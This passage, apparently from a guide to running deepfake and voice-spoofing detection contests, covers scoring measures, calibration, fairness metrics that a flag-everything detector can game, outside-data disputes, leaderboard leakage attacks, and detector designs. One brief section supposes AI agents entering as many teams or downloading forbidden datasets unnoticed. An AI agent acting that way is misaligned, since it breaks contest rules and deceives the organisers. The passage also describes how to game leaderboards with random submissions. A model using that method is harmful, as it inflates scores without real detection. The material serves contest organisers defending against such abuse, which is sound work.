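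The speaker verification track also got a new measure, the a-DCF. It scores the combined accept-or-reject output of the detector and the verification software, so it works for programs that cannot be split into those two parts. In this track, the choice of measure changed the ranking. In the closed condition, team T24 placed ahead of T47 by a-DCF (0.295 against 0.317) but behind it by t-DCF (0.618 against 0.526).

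### When the winner accepts every fake

To find out whether a threshold fixed beforehand would work, the organisers also computed the *actual DCF*, or actDCF. It requires each score to be a *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how many times more probable a clip is if it is genuine than if it is fake. A user can then calculate the threshold from the costs before seeing any test clips. Accepting a clip has the lower expected cost when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1/β, so the score must exceed −log(1.90), or about −0.64.

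Team T45 won the open condition of the detection track with scores between 0 and 1. Every one of them was above −0.64, so at the preset threshold the best detector in the contest accepted every clip, fakes included. T27, which came third, had calibrated its scores by logistic regression, a standard method that fits a scale and an offset to labelled examples. These are the figures from Wang and colleagues for the leading entries and for two from the closed condition:

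| Team and condition | Rank | EER | minDCF | actDCF | C_llr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45, open | 1 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T36, open | 2 | 3.41% | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| T27, open | 3 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |
| T32, closed | 1 | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| T24, closed | 3 | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.42 |

The last column is the *cost of log-likelihood ratios*. Where actDCF tests a single threshold, C_llr sums up how good the scores would be for decisions under many different costs and frequencies. With s for a clip's score:

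C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e^(−s)) over genuine clips + average of log₂(1 + e^s) over fakes]

A detector that gives every clip a score of 0, meaning no evidence either way, gets a C_llr of 1. Confident mistakes push it higher, and one of the official baselines reached 4.0. T45's C_llr of 0.79 was due mostly to its scale, which ran from 0 to 1. The best possible detector on that scale would separate the clips perfectly, giving every genuine clip a 1 and every fake a 0, and would still have a C_llr of about 0.73, because a log-likelihood ratio of 1 is only weak evidence and 0 is none.

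If a score y is really a probability that the clip is genuine, it can be fixed by applying the *logit* function, log(y/(1 − y)), which turns it into log-odds. When Wang and colleagues did this to T45's scores, the detection cost fell sharply over a wide range of assumed spoofing rates. In the ten-clip example, the preset threshold of −0.64 accepts all ten clips when applied to the original scores, and actDCF is 1.0. After the logit, the same threshold corresponds to an original score of about 0.345, so the real clip at 0.35 just passes and the fake at 0.30 does not. actDCF then equals minDCF at 0.40, but this match is lucky. Log-odds equal a log-likelihood ratio only if the detector's probabilities reflect an equal mix of real and fake clips. Those of a detector trained mostly on fakes may not, which is one reason to fit the calibration to labelled data, as T27 did.

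The organisers did not rank by actDCF because a high value can come from poor separation of the classes, poor calibration, or both, and the number alone does not show which. Better separation may take months of work on new architectures, while simple processing of the scores can often fix calibration. Ranking by actDCF could place a promising detector low only because its scores were poorly calibrated. T45 would have dropped from first place into a fourteen-way tie for twentieth among 34 entries.

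That is a good argument for a research contest, but if calibration is so easy, requiring it would add little work for entrants. The organisers only encouraged calibrated scores, which could not improve anyone's rank, and 14 of the 34 open entries had an actDCF of exactly 1. A team that calibrates one detector may not calibrate the next. T27's entry in the closed condition, for example, had an actDCF of 1.09, which is worse than accepting everything. A calibration fitted on development data may also fail on new attacks, and minDCF would not show this because its threshold is chosen using the test labels.

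Organisers could avoid most of the trade-off by calibrating the scores themselves. The 2019 rules already required teams to submit scores for both the development and test sets. Organisers could fit the same simple calibration method to each team's development scores, apply it to that team's test scores, and rank the entries by actDCF. A promising detector would then not be penalised for an unusual score scale, but it would still be penalised if its threshold failed on new attacks. Wang and colleagues say that future editions may use a calibration-sensitive measure to rank entries.

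### Log loss and the value of caution

The Deepfake Detection Challenge ranked entries by a loss computed from the values of their scores. Each entry gave every video a probability p of being fake. The loss was −log(p) if the video was fake and −log(1 − p) if it was real, averaged over the test set. An entry that answered 0.5 for every video would have a loss of 0.693. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report that about 40% of the submissions did worse than that.

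Under log loss, an answer given with 99% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.11 for a right answer and 2.3 for a wrong one. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% therefore reduces the penalty for each correct answer by about 0.1 and increases the penalty for each mistake by 2.3, which improves the score only if the detector is right more than 96% of the time. A detector that is right on 90 videos out of 100 has a log loss of 0.47 if it always answers with 99% confidence and 0.33 if it always answers with 90%, though it makes the same mistakes in both cases.

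In principle, log loss is a good measure because a detector scores best on average by giving its actual estimate of the probability that a video is fake. But detectors tend to be overconfident on material unlike their training data, and the final test contained a lot of such material. A team that expected this could improve its log loss by pulling every score towards 0.5, without detecting any more fakes. The winner's results fit that pattern. Meta reports that the winner had a log loss of 0.428 and an accuracy of 65.18% on the same videos. Even if the winner's correct answers had added nothing to the loss, its mistakes could have added only 1.23 each on average, which corresponds to about 71% confidence in the wrong answer.

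Log loss also depended on the mix of real and fake videos. Fakes made up 84% of the training videos but half of the test videos. A program that had learned only the training mix would answer 0.84 every time and get a log loss of 1.00, well above the 0.693 for answering 0.5. C_llr avoids this problem because it scores likelihood ratios, which describe the evidence in a clip and let the user supply the frequency of fakes separately. It is otherwise nearly the same as log loss, but uses base 2 and gives each class half the weight.

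Confident errors can also decide rankings. The average losses of the winner and the runner-up differed by 0.00044. Over 10,000 videos, that is a total difference of 4.4, which is less than the loss from one wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence. If the runner-up made one such mistake, correcting it would have put it in first place.

To judge a detector for a platform where most uploads are genuine, Dolhansky and colleagues preferred precision, adjusted for how rare fakes are, to log loss. They still ranked by log loss because the adjusted precision was often tiny and somewhat noisy, and they only needed to put the entrants in order.

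### What an average hides

Half of the final test videos came from the internet, and the other half were new videos made for the contest. Dolhansky and colleagues break down the log loss of the five winning entries:

| Entry | All videos | Contest videos | Internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
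| Eighteen Years Old | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

The overall figure of 0.43 averages good results on the contest's own videos with results on internet videos that are about the same as always answering 0.5, so readers could mistake it for the score of a moderately good detector. NTechLab did best of the five on the contest videos and worst on the internet videos.

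Log loss can also make a detector look worse than it is. On the internet videos, the best submissions reached an AUROC of 0.734, so they scored fakes above real videos more often than chance. NTechLab, which placed third, had the worst log loss of the five on those videos, but the highest precision when the threshold was set to catch a moderate share of the fakes (0.82, against 0.76 for Seferbekov). A human reviewer working down a list of suspected fakes might well have preferred NTechLab's entry.

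Averages over people also hide differences between groups. A detector can have a low overall error rate and still flag genuine pictures of dark-skinned women as fake far more often than those of light-skinned men. A contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference aimed to measure such gaps, but its ranking failed.

In their proposal for the contest, Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, divided faces into six groups by gender and by light, medium or dark skin. They planned to rank each entry on four fairness measures and average the four ranks. *FYC* (2026), a later paper on making detectors fairer, spells out the same four measures. Each is built from gaps between the best and worst group:

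- demographic parity: the gap in the share of images flagged as fake
- max equalized odds: the larger of the gap in fakes caught and the gap in real images wrongly flagged
- equal odds: those two gaps added together
- overall accuracy equality: the gap in accuracy

A detector might be tested on two groups, with half the images in each group fake. If it catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real images in the first group, and catches 85% and wrongly flags 15% in the second, its gaps on the four measures are 2.5, 10, 15 and 7.5 percentage points. A program that calls every image fake would have a gap of zero on all four, because it catches every fake and wrongly flags every real image in both groups.

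According to TranSpread's news release *Fairness or folly?* (2026), the top two teams got near-perfect fairness scores because their detectors classified every image as fake at the fixed threshold of 0.5. This gave them 50% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 100%. The release quotes the organisers as calling their evaluation framework "fundamentally broken".

As a safeguard, the proposal admitted only detectors that beat the baseline on a measure of usefulness such as AUROC. But AUROC does not depend on a threshold, while the fairness measures were computed at a threshold of 0.5. A detector that ranks the images well but scores them all above 0.5 can pass the AUROC test and get perfect fairness by flagging every image as fake. The same mismatch between score scale and threshold made T45 accept every clip, but here it helps the entrant. Requiring a minimum accuracy might not have prevented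 this either, because the test collection described in the proposal had about 209,000 generated images and 9,500 real ones, so calling every image fake would be 96% accurate.

These results also limit what the contest can show about methods. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection*, credit the top entry's fairness to selecting training data carefully, combining specialised networks, and using test-time augmentation, in which a detector scores several altered copies of each image. The top entry kept the highest of those scores, according to TranSpread. Ant International, the payments company that won, announced "superior fairness and accuracy across diverse demographics". But a detector that flags everything has equal error rates across groups, whatever its design, so the fairness scores are no evidence for those methods. The winning detector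 may well still order images better than its rivals do.

The organisers now recommend that each team report several operating points, showing how much usefulness it gives up for each gain in fairness. Other researchers use simpler safeguards. *FYC* compares overall accuracy with the original detector's, to catch methods that close a gap only by making results worse for everyone. *FairReL* (2026), another paper on fair deepfake detection, points out that raising the threshold can shrink a gap in false positives to almost nothing. It therefore sets the threshold so that the detector catches 90% of fakes in held-out data, keeps that threshold for every test set, and reports how many fakes the detector catches in each. A contest could adopt both safeguards with a few lines of scoring code.

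### Choosing a measure and testing it

The choice should start from what somebody will do with the scores.

| Use of the scores | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing early methods, with no agreed costs | EER or AUROC | Says nothing about a preset threshold |
| Accepting or rejecting items automatically | actDCF, with minDCF beside it | Depends on the assumed costs and frequencies |
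| Weighing one item as evidence | C_llr | A few confident mistakes can dominate |
| Reading scores as probabilities, with a known share of fakes | Log loss | Changes when the share of fakes changes |
| Sending the most suspicious items to human reviewers | Precision at the number they can review | Noisy when fakes are rare |

For the automatic case, an organiser has to state the costs, and people will disagree about them. Wang and colleagues' tenfold cost and 5% spoofing rate are assumptions, and a bank and a social network would choose different values. Publishing such assumptions is still better than using EER, which lets the organiser avoid the argument by treating the two error rates as equally important. The organiser can recompute the ranking with β halved and doubled and, if the winner changes, should report the winner under each set of costs.

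Before the contest opens, the organiser should try to win it with four programs that detect nothing. One accepts everything, one rejects everything, one always answers 0.5 and one answers at random. If any of them beats the baseline, the measure is bad, and entrants will eventually discover this, even by accident. This test would have taken minutes in the fairness contest. Faulty measures have also caused trouble in trojan-detection contests, where the items are models and there are far fewer of them.

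Organizers can also run a useful test by compressing a working baseline's scores into a narrow range without changing their order. If the baseline's rank drops sharply, entrants need to be told in advance that calibration counts. If its rank stays the same, the contest will not show whether the winning detector is usable at a fixed threshold.

The organiser can also check small margins by drawing a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats, and recomputing the ranking a thousand times, with a new draw each time. If two entries keep swapping places, as the top two in the Deepfake Detection Challenge probably would have, sharing the prize is more honest than picking a winner by the fourth decimal place. The script that runs this check can also report each entry's result for every attack, source and group of people. In ASVspoof 5's open condition, the winner's overall minDCF was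 0.075, but the typical minDCF among the better half of entries was 0.33 on the hardest attack, a voice-cloning system that anyone could download.

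## Setting the rules on data, submissions and prizes

Meta (then Facebook) ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on the contest platform Kaggle, with a prize pool of $1 million. Half of it was for first place, according to Packt's *Introducing the competition*. When Meta announced the winners on 12 June 2020, it said that the top two teams in the preliminary standings had used outside data that the rules did not allow. The team that lost first place was All Faces Are Real.

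### The dispute over outside data

The rules allowed outside data on two conditions, according to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner*, a news article from two days later. The data had to be available to every entrant at no cost, and the team had to post access to it on the contest's forum before the entry deadline. The team All Faces Are Real had compiled a set of face images by hand from YouTube videos with a CC-BY licence, which permits commercial use. It had also used Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of photographs.

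By the team's account, Meta and Kaggle agreed that it had met both conditions but said it had broken separate rules on the documentation winners had to supply. They asked for permission from the people in the images, which the team did not have, and it had no way of identifying them. The team also reported that Meta thought some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights" but did not specify which data. The team said it had not knowingly tried to get around any rule, and asked why Kaggle had never explained that outside data also had to meet the stricter documentation rules.

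Meta's announcement gave little reasoning, but the organisers' paper suggests a better case. Dolhansky and colleagues used paid actors who agreed to have their faces manipulated, because earlier datasets had used people who never consented. The rights holder of a video can grant a CC-BY licence but can't consent on behalf of everyone in it. Meta had paid thousands of actors for this reason, so it would have looked inconsistent if it had then awarded $500,000 for a detector trained on the faces of people who may never have consented.

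The paper also states that the rules prohibited YouTube data and describes a trap for entrants who used it. The organisers overlaid the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on some of the genuine test videos and none of the fake ones. A detector that had learned from those channels to associate the logos with fakes would classify those genuine videos as fake.

The two conditions that Synced quotes do not mention YouTube, however. Selim Seferbekov, the eventual winner, had asked on the forum how the organisers would check that teams complied with the rule on outside data. He had also asked about YouTube videos, and that question went unanswered for three months. Meta had a good reason to require consent, but it should have stated this requirement in the rule on outside data, and it had months of warning that entrants found the rule unclear.

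All Faces Are Real is still seventh on the final leaderboard that Meta published. Each team could enter two final submissions, so the seventh-place entry may have been the team's other one. Gábor Fodor, a top-ranked Kaggle competitor, called the outcome a "semi-disqualification" and said it undermined entrants' trust. The rules gave the team little recourse because they limited any award in a dispute to the entrant's actual expenses, up to ten dollars.

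Since then, contests have stated the requirement earlier. Under the rules of DrivenData's *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge*, entrants may use outside data only if they hold "all rights, licenses and permissions", and top teams will have to certify this in writing. Another DrivenData contest has a simpler rule, which allows any free public data under an open licence that permits commercial use, such as CC-BY. All Faces Are Real would probably have satisfied the second rule. Under the first, it would have had to decide whether "permissions" included those of the people in the videos, the question that caused the trouble in 2020. When an entrant asked about licences in the DrivenData forum thread *About External Data*, the organisers quoted the certification rule and told the entrant to supply the licence for each dataset.

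An organiser can do better by keeping a public list of approved datasets. Entrants propose additions until a fixed date, and the organiser publishes a decision on each one. This takes staff time, but much less than a dispute over half a million dollars.

### Closed and open conditions

Outside data also makes rankings harder to interpret. If one team trains on a hundred times as much speech as another and wins, nobody can tell whether its method was better. Until the fifth edition, ASVspoof avoided this problem by requiring all teams to use the same training data. But by then the best published detectors relied on *foundation models*, large networks that have already learned general features of speech from huge collections of recordings. Excluding them would have made the contest less relevant to current practice.

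Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the closed and open conditions separately. The closed condition banned outside speech, except that teams in the speaker verification track could also use VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity speech. In the open condition, neither the added data nor the foundation models' training data could include speakers or utterances from the test set, or recordings used to make the test fakes.

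That restriction excluded models trained on Libri-Light, a large collection of audiobook recordings, because it contains speakers from the test set. A model trained on a test speaker's real voice, perhaps on the very recordings used in the test, might tell genuine clips from clones by their similarity to its training data, which would not help it with an unfamiliar speaker. The organisers wanted to permit models trained on LibriSpeech, a smaller and very widely used collection from the same source, so they removed every LibriSpeech speaker from the test set, as Wang and colleagues explain in their 2024 summary of the contest. It is easier to adapt the test data to widely used models in this way before recruiting entrants than after.

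Results in the detection track differed greatly between the closed and open conditions. The best closed entry had a minDCF of 0.244, which would have placed it 24th in the open condition. Team T47 had a minDCF of 0.266 in both conditions, which placed it second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one. Team T27 came 21st in the closed condition and third in the open one. A single ranking with free choice of data would mostly have shown which teams had used a good foundation model.

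Wang and colleagues concede that the open condition does not allow fair comparisons of methods, because teams start from different foundation models. They defend it as realistic, since forgers and defenders are likely to draw on the same public data. An organiser who can run only one condition has to choose between comparing methods and finding out how well detectors can currently perform. The closed condition also depends on teams being honest about their training data. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 received scores rather than programs, and could not tell from the scores what data a detector was trained on.

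Contests need a similar rule about the source of their own test material. DrivenData's contest on finding copied videos took all its videos from a public collection, YFCC100M, and forbade training on that collection except for the part that the organisers supplied. In the NTIRE 2026 contest on degraded face images, teams could train on any public dataset, and every contest image derived from CelebV-HQ, which is public. An entrant who matched a test image to its original video could see whether the face had been swapped.

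### Releasing the test files or running the code

NTIRE 2026 had 337 participants and 57 submissions on its final leaderboard. The organisers gave teams only 1,000 training images, mostly as examples of the degradations to expect, and 100 unlabelled validation images. The test images, also unlabelled, came out 24 hours before the deadline.

The short deadline, meant to stop teams from training on the test images, made this harder but not impossible. At ten seconds an image, one person can label 1,000 images by eye in under three hours. A team can also skip hand-labelling by having its detector label the images and then retraining it on the labels with the highest confidence. Hopf and colleagues say they could not rule out hand-labelling, so they also ran the top seven teams' programs on the second, private set.

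All seven teams had a lower AUROC on the private set, by between 0.5 and 8 points. The private set included one more forging method and two more unusual degradations, so the drop is not evidence of cheating. Hopf and colleagues saw no major changes in the ranking and concluded that nobody had tuned a detector to the test images. Six of the seven teams stayed in the same order, but Ant International, which had led on the public test, fell from 92.3% to 86.9% and finished third. ShallowReal, which had been 0.16 points behind, fell only to 91.7% and won.

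The Deepfake Detection Challenge ran every final entry on hidden videos, as TrojAI did with hidden models on a sealed server. Dolhansky and colleagues gave each program one graphics processor and 90 hours to score 10,000 videos, or about 32 seconds per video. Most programs finished within ten hours. If all 2,114 teams had used both of their final submissions at ten hours each, the organisers would have needed about 42,000 hours of processor time. Some submitted code will also crash. Meta's researchers, who could not win a prize, entered the contest, but their final submission is missing from the leaderboard because it had run-time problems on the hidden videos.

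Running the programs is costly, but having them protects organisers against cheating and lets them test the detectors again later without asking the teams. Wang and colleagues had only scores, so to try the leading open-condition detectors on other datasets, they had to ask the five teams to do the scoring, and four agreed. NTIRE's compromise is probably the best one for an organiser on a small budget. Everybody gets the files, but only the leaders have to hand over working code, so the organiser runs seven programs instead of 57.

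### How a leaderboard leaks

A leaderboard reveals some information about the test data even when the data stay on the organiser's machines, and luck can also inflate the top score. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest with equal numbers of real and fake items, and all guess at random. Each person's accuracy will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of items. The best of the 1,000 will usually score a little over three standard deviations above the average. With 10,000 items that is about 52%, but with 100 items it is about 66%, which could look like a promising detector.

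Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on this kind of luck. For k submissions and n items:

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 submissions, there is a 95% chance that every score is within 2.3 points of its true value if the test set has 10,000 items, and within 23 points if it has 100. But this holds only if entrants choose all their submissions before they see any scores. On a real leaderboard, they use each score to decide what to try next.

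An entrant can exploit this without building a detector by submitting 1,000 files of random answers and noting each score. A file that scores 50.5% agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than it disagrees, so each of its answers is very weak evidence about one label. The entrant reverses every answer in the files that score below 50%, then combines the evidence by taking a majority vote over all the files. With k files and n hidden labels, the share of correct answers is roughly Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

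| Items behind the leaderboard | Best of 1,000 random guessers | Majority vote using all 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 66% | about 99% |
| 1,000 | about 55% | about 79% |
| 10,000 | about 52% | about 60% |

On new items, this entrant would score 50% again, because the vote is only a list of answers to the old ones. Honest teams do a milder version of the same thing when they keep whichever changes raised their score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, which by 2024 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The table does not apply directly, because nobody solves those puzzles by guessing at random, but picking the luckiest of many similar programs inflates scores there too.

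Besides keeping the final ranking separate, organisers can limit the number of submissions. ASVspoof 5 allowed each team four submissions a day for almost six weeks, or about 160 in total, and scored them on a subset of the test data. Each team then had three days to make a single final submission. The sources differ on which data was used to score it. The 2024 summary mentions the whole test set, while the submission page that Wang and colleagues set up specifies the remaining clips. Using only the remaining clips is safer, because teams have had no feedback on them.

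### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals less information. It scores submissions by error rate, so lower is better, and the organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point.

1. The first submission's error rate goes on the board, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
2. For each later submission, the organiser computes the error rate privately and compares it with the best one on the board.
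3. If the new rate is lower by more than η, the board shows it, again rounded.
4. Otherwise, the board repeats the old best and the entrant learns nothing else.

Suppose an entrant guesses at random on 10,000 items, and the first file has an error rate of 50%. Nearly all the later files are within a point of that, so they get the same reply and the entrant cannot tell good files from bad. Eventually one file has an error rate just under 49%, and the board shows 49%. The next improvement requires an error rate below 48%, which a random file reaches about once in 30,000 attempts.

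The mathematical guarantee depends on the board revealing little. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the board can change only about 1/η times and show only about 1/η different values. That limits the number of histories an entrant could see, and therefore the number of submissions that could result. Blum and Hardt apply the bound on luck to all these possible submissions at once. They find that the error in the best displayed score grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with √k.

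For a contest of realistic size, the guarantee is weak. With 1,000 submissions, 10,000 items and the best choice of η, their inequality guarantees only that the best score displayed is within about 16 points of the true best score. The method did better in their tests, where an attack designed to inflate scores soon distorted a Kaggle-style leaderboard but barely affected the Ladder. On submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the two leaderboards were nearly the same. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the leaderboard uses few items, which is when contests most need protection.

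### How much entrants really overfit

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) checked whether teams in ordinary contests fit their programs to the public test items. It compared public leaderboard scores from 120 Kaggle contests with scores on a separate test set that each contest used only once, for the final ranking. Such overfitting would have made the public scores much better than the final ones. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

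That surprised many people. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also calls it surprising, and points to a similar result for ImageNet, a much-reused set of labelled photographs. Models ranked in nearly the same order when other researchers tested them on newly collected pictures. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together over the course of a contest, though in some contests they are far apart.

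One plausible explanation is that most entrants are trying to build something that works, and a few hundred honest attempts reveal far less through a leaderboard than the attack in the table does. But the finding covers only one kind of failure. Kaggle's public and private items usually come from the same test set, so a detector that relies on a shortcut will score equally well on both.

In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, accuracy fell on unseen videos mostly because the material changed, rather than because the leading teams had fitted their detectors to the public leaderboard. The five winners did well on the half of the final test made up of the contest's own new videos and badly only on the half taken from the internet. If they had mainly fitted their detectors to the leaderboard, they would have done badly on both halves. The leaderboard still predicted the final order poorly (the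 runner-up had been 37th).

An organiser with thousands of test items can protect well enough against leakage with a daily submission limit and a final test on separate items. Extra effort is better spent on making the final test different in kind from the training data. If each item is expensive to produce, as when each one is a trained model, the test may have only a few hundred items. In that case, the organiser should allow few submissions, round the public scores, and keep the items that decide the result off the leaderboard.

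### Names, code and prizes

Submission limits apply per team, so they only work if the organiser knows who is on each team. But many contests let entrants hide their names from the public. ASVspoof 5 used an anonymised leaderboard, and its organisers do not name teams that failed to supply a valid description of their system. In the open condition of the detection track, 13 of the 34 entries lacked one. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) describes a contest on generating speech and on verifying speakers despite forgeries, and it lets entrants in the generation track register under an anonymous identifier.

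Anonymity probably brings in companies that would rather not see their product publicly ranked low, but it also means readers learn a score without learning how the team got it. Even for the winner of ASVspoof 5's closed detection ranking, Wang and colleagues list the method used to combine its three detectors as "unknown" and have no paper to cite for it. A sensible rule is to let any team stay anonymous to the public but not to the organiser, and to require a full description from any team that wants to be ranked.

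Organisers can make prizes conditional on winners releasing their code. In some of its contests, DrivenData pays winners only if they release their code under the MIT License, which lets anyone reuse it, and the software it depends on must also be open to commercial use. The IJCAI 2025 Deepfake Workshop required winners to publish their training code, settings and evaluation code. Such rules discourage firms that sell detectors, so an organiser who wants those firms to take part may have to offer them a category without prize money.

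Publishing a detector also helps forgers, who can test their fakes on it until one gets through. Meta had teams from Oxford, Singapore and Munich try to fool the winning models from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, to find weaknesses before the winners released their code. Contests that pay for successful attacks face a harder problem, because the winning entry is itself a way of doing harm.

### Entries written by AI agents

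The conditions that Hopf and colleagues describe for NTIRE 2026 cover data, time and the number of submissions. They do not distinguish between detectors written by people and those written by AI agents. This is a reasonable default, because a detector's error rate on hidden images does not depend on who wrote it, and organisers would struggle to enforce a ban on AI-written detectors.

Agents do make the other rules harder to enforce. One person can run many agents, enter each as a separate team, and so see many more scores. The Ladder has the same weakness if it keeps a separate record for each team. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping a record for each rank instead, so that a new account gains nothing. An agent with internet access may also download a forbidden dataset, or find the original videos behind a test set, without the team noticing. For a closed condition, the organiser could retrain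 the leading entries from the supplied data alone and check that the results roughly match.

The rules should also make the team responsible for whatever its agent did, and require the agent's log of experiments along with the code. If an agent tried 500 designs and kept one, readers need to know about the other 499 to judge how much of the result was luck.

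## What the leaderboards led entrants to build

The team that won the first ASVspoof contest, in 2015, chose by hand what its detector would measure in each clip. By the fifth edition, in 2024, the five leading teams in the open condition of the detection track each built their detector on one of two large speech models that other researchers had trained.

| Edition and task | Input to the winner's detectors | Classifier | Detectors combined | EER |
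|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hand-made acoustic features | Statistical models | – | 1.2% |
| 2017 | Spectrograms and hand-made features | Small convolutional network, with two other detectors | 3 | 6.7% |
| 2019, synthetic and converted speech | Spectrograms | Image-recognition networks | 7 | 0.2% |
| 2021, speech sent over telephone systems | Waveforms and spectrograms | Convolutional and recurrent networks | Several | 1.3% |
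| 2024, open condition | Output of a pretrained speech model | Several neural networks | 6 | 2.6% |

The error rates do not show progress from row to row, because the organisers changed the forgeries and the recording conditions each time.

### Speech, edition by edition

A hand-made feature is a fixed calculation that turns sound into a short list of numbers. The usual method cuts a clip into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, measures the energy in each frequency band, takes logarithms and condenses the result into a few dozen numbers called cepstral coefficients. Designers then added calculations aimed at known weaknesses of speech synthesis. People barely hear phase (how the waves that make up a sound line up in time), so the synthesisers of the period simplified it, and detectors could catch this by measuring phase. Synthesisers also reproduced changes between frames poorly.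 *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* reports that some detectors did better using only those changes than using them together with the coefficients.

The 2015 winner combined standard cepstral coefficients with a second set modelled on the inner ear, which also drew on phase. Like the simple detector that Chettri and Sturm examined, it compared a statistical model of genuine speech with one of fakes. Among the top five entries, it did worst on the five forging methods in the training data, with an EER of 0.41% against 0.003% for the fourth-placed team, but best on the five new methods, at 2.0% against 5.2%. If the organisers had tested only the familiar methods, the fourth-placed team would have beaten the winner.

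The 2017 task was to detect replayed speech, and the winners treated it as image recognition. In *Audio-replay attack detection countermeasures*, Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and colleagues (2017) turned each clip into a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis, frequency along the other and brightness showing energy. They fed these images to a convolutional network, which slides small filters over each one. The first layers respond to simple local patterns and later layers to combinations of them, and training adjusts these filters until they pick up whatever separates replayed speech from the original. The team used a "light" network, originally designed for face recognition, in which each layer computes two versions of its output and keeps the larger value at every point. This network alone had an equal error rate (EER) of 7.3%, compared with 12.3% for the runner-up's whole entry.

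By 2019 the winning entry for synthetic and converted speech was an average of seven neural networks, all using designs from image recognition. The team cut the audio into frames of different lengths, so that some networks received finer detail in time and others finer detail in frequency.

The 2021 organisers sent their test clips through telephone systems or media compression, but teams could train only on the clean recordings of 2019. The rules banned outside speech but allowed compression software. Many entrants therefore degraded their training data, a technique called *augmentation*, by passing clean clips through codecs so that the detector had to learn signs of forgery that survive compression. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the results, includes a table of the leading entries. All five leading teams in the deepfake task used codecs this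 way, but only two of the five in the telephone task did, including the winner. The other three added noise or echo or changed the speed.

The pretrained models of the fifth edition, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, learn from huge amounts of unlabelled speech by predicting short hidden stretches of audio from the surrounding sound. Their output, a long list of numbers for each fraction of a second, replaces the hand-made features. A team adds a small classifier and trains it together with the pretrained model on clips labelled real or fake. This may work so well because a model that has learned to predict genuine speech in detail also picks up small departures from it.

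### Video, one frame at a time

Selim Seferbekov's winning program in the Deepfake Detection Challenge was simpler than most of these. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023) says the program splits a video into frames, finds the face in each one, crops out the background, and uses an image classifier called EfficientNet to score the face as real or fake. *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, by Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, two entrants from the research group IQT Labs, says it averages the scores of 32 frames. EfficientNet had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs, so it had filters for edges and textures. These suited the task because Dolhansky and colleagues had made their fakes by generating a small square face, pasting it into the original frame and blending the edges, which can leave traces in any single frame.

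The training clips showed only 486 people, so a network could memorise faces instead of learning the signs of a swap. The leading teams altered the training images to try to prevent this, a technique called augmentation. Seferbekov removed parts of the face, so the network could not rely on any one of them. The runner-up used a second network to find the areas that most affected the verdict, then zoomed in on them or hid them. The third-placed team blended fake frames with the real frames they came from, in varying proportions. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias concluded that augmentation mattered more than the choice of network.

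The winners' networks were similar anyway. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021) counts three EfficientNet entries among the five winners. Meta exaggerated when it announced that all of them had used EfficientNet, since its own researchers' paper lists Xception for the runner-up.

None of the five entries used sound. The third, fourth and fifth entries included some networks that looked at several frames together, but the top two judged each frame separately. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias built both a sound detector and one that followed a face over 30 frames. Each addition improved their score on the public leaderboard, but their final log loss was 0.56, compared with the winner's 0.43.

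The organisers' choices partly explain this. They swapped the voices in some videos but did not count those swaps as deepfakes, and they chose which voices to swap without regard to whether the face was fake, so spotting a forged voice did not help a detector classify the video. They also made most of the fakes with one family of face-swapping software, whose output stays fairly steady from frame to frame. Another method produced faces that looked convincing in a still but jumped visibly in motion. If the organisers had made most of the fakes with that method, detectors that compare frames would probably have had the advantage.

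Meta also noticed that no leading entry used traditional image forensics, such as checking for the noise pattern that a particular camera sensor leaves. Meta could not tell whether those methods fail on compressed video or whether the people who know them had not entered.

### What an ensemble buys

Combining several detectors, which makes an *ensemble*, is the most reliable way to climb a ranking. Suppose the error in each detector's score has variance σ², and the errors of any two detectors have correlation ρ. The average of k such scores then has an error variance of:

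σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With seven detectors, the variance falls by 86% if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) but by only 17% if ρ is 0.8, so using detectors that make different errors matters more than using many of them.

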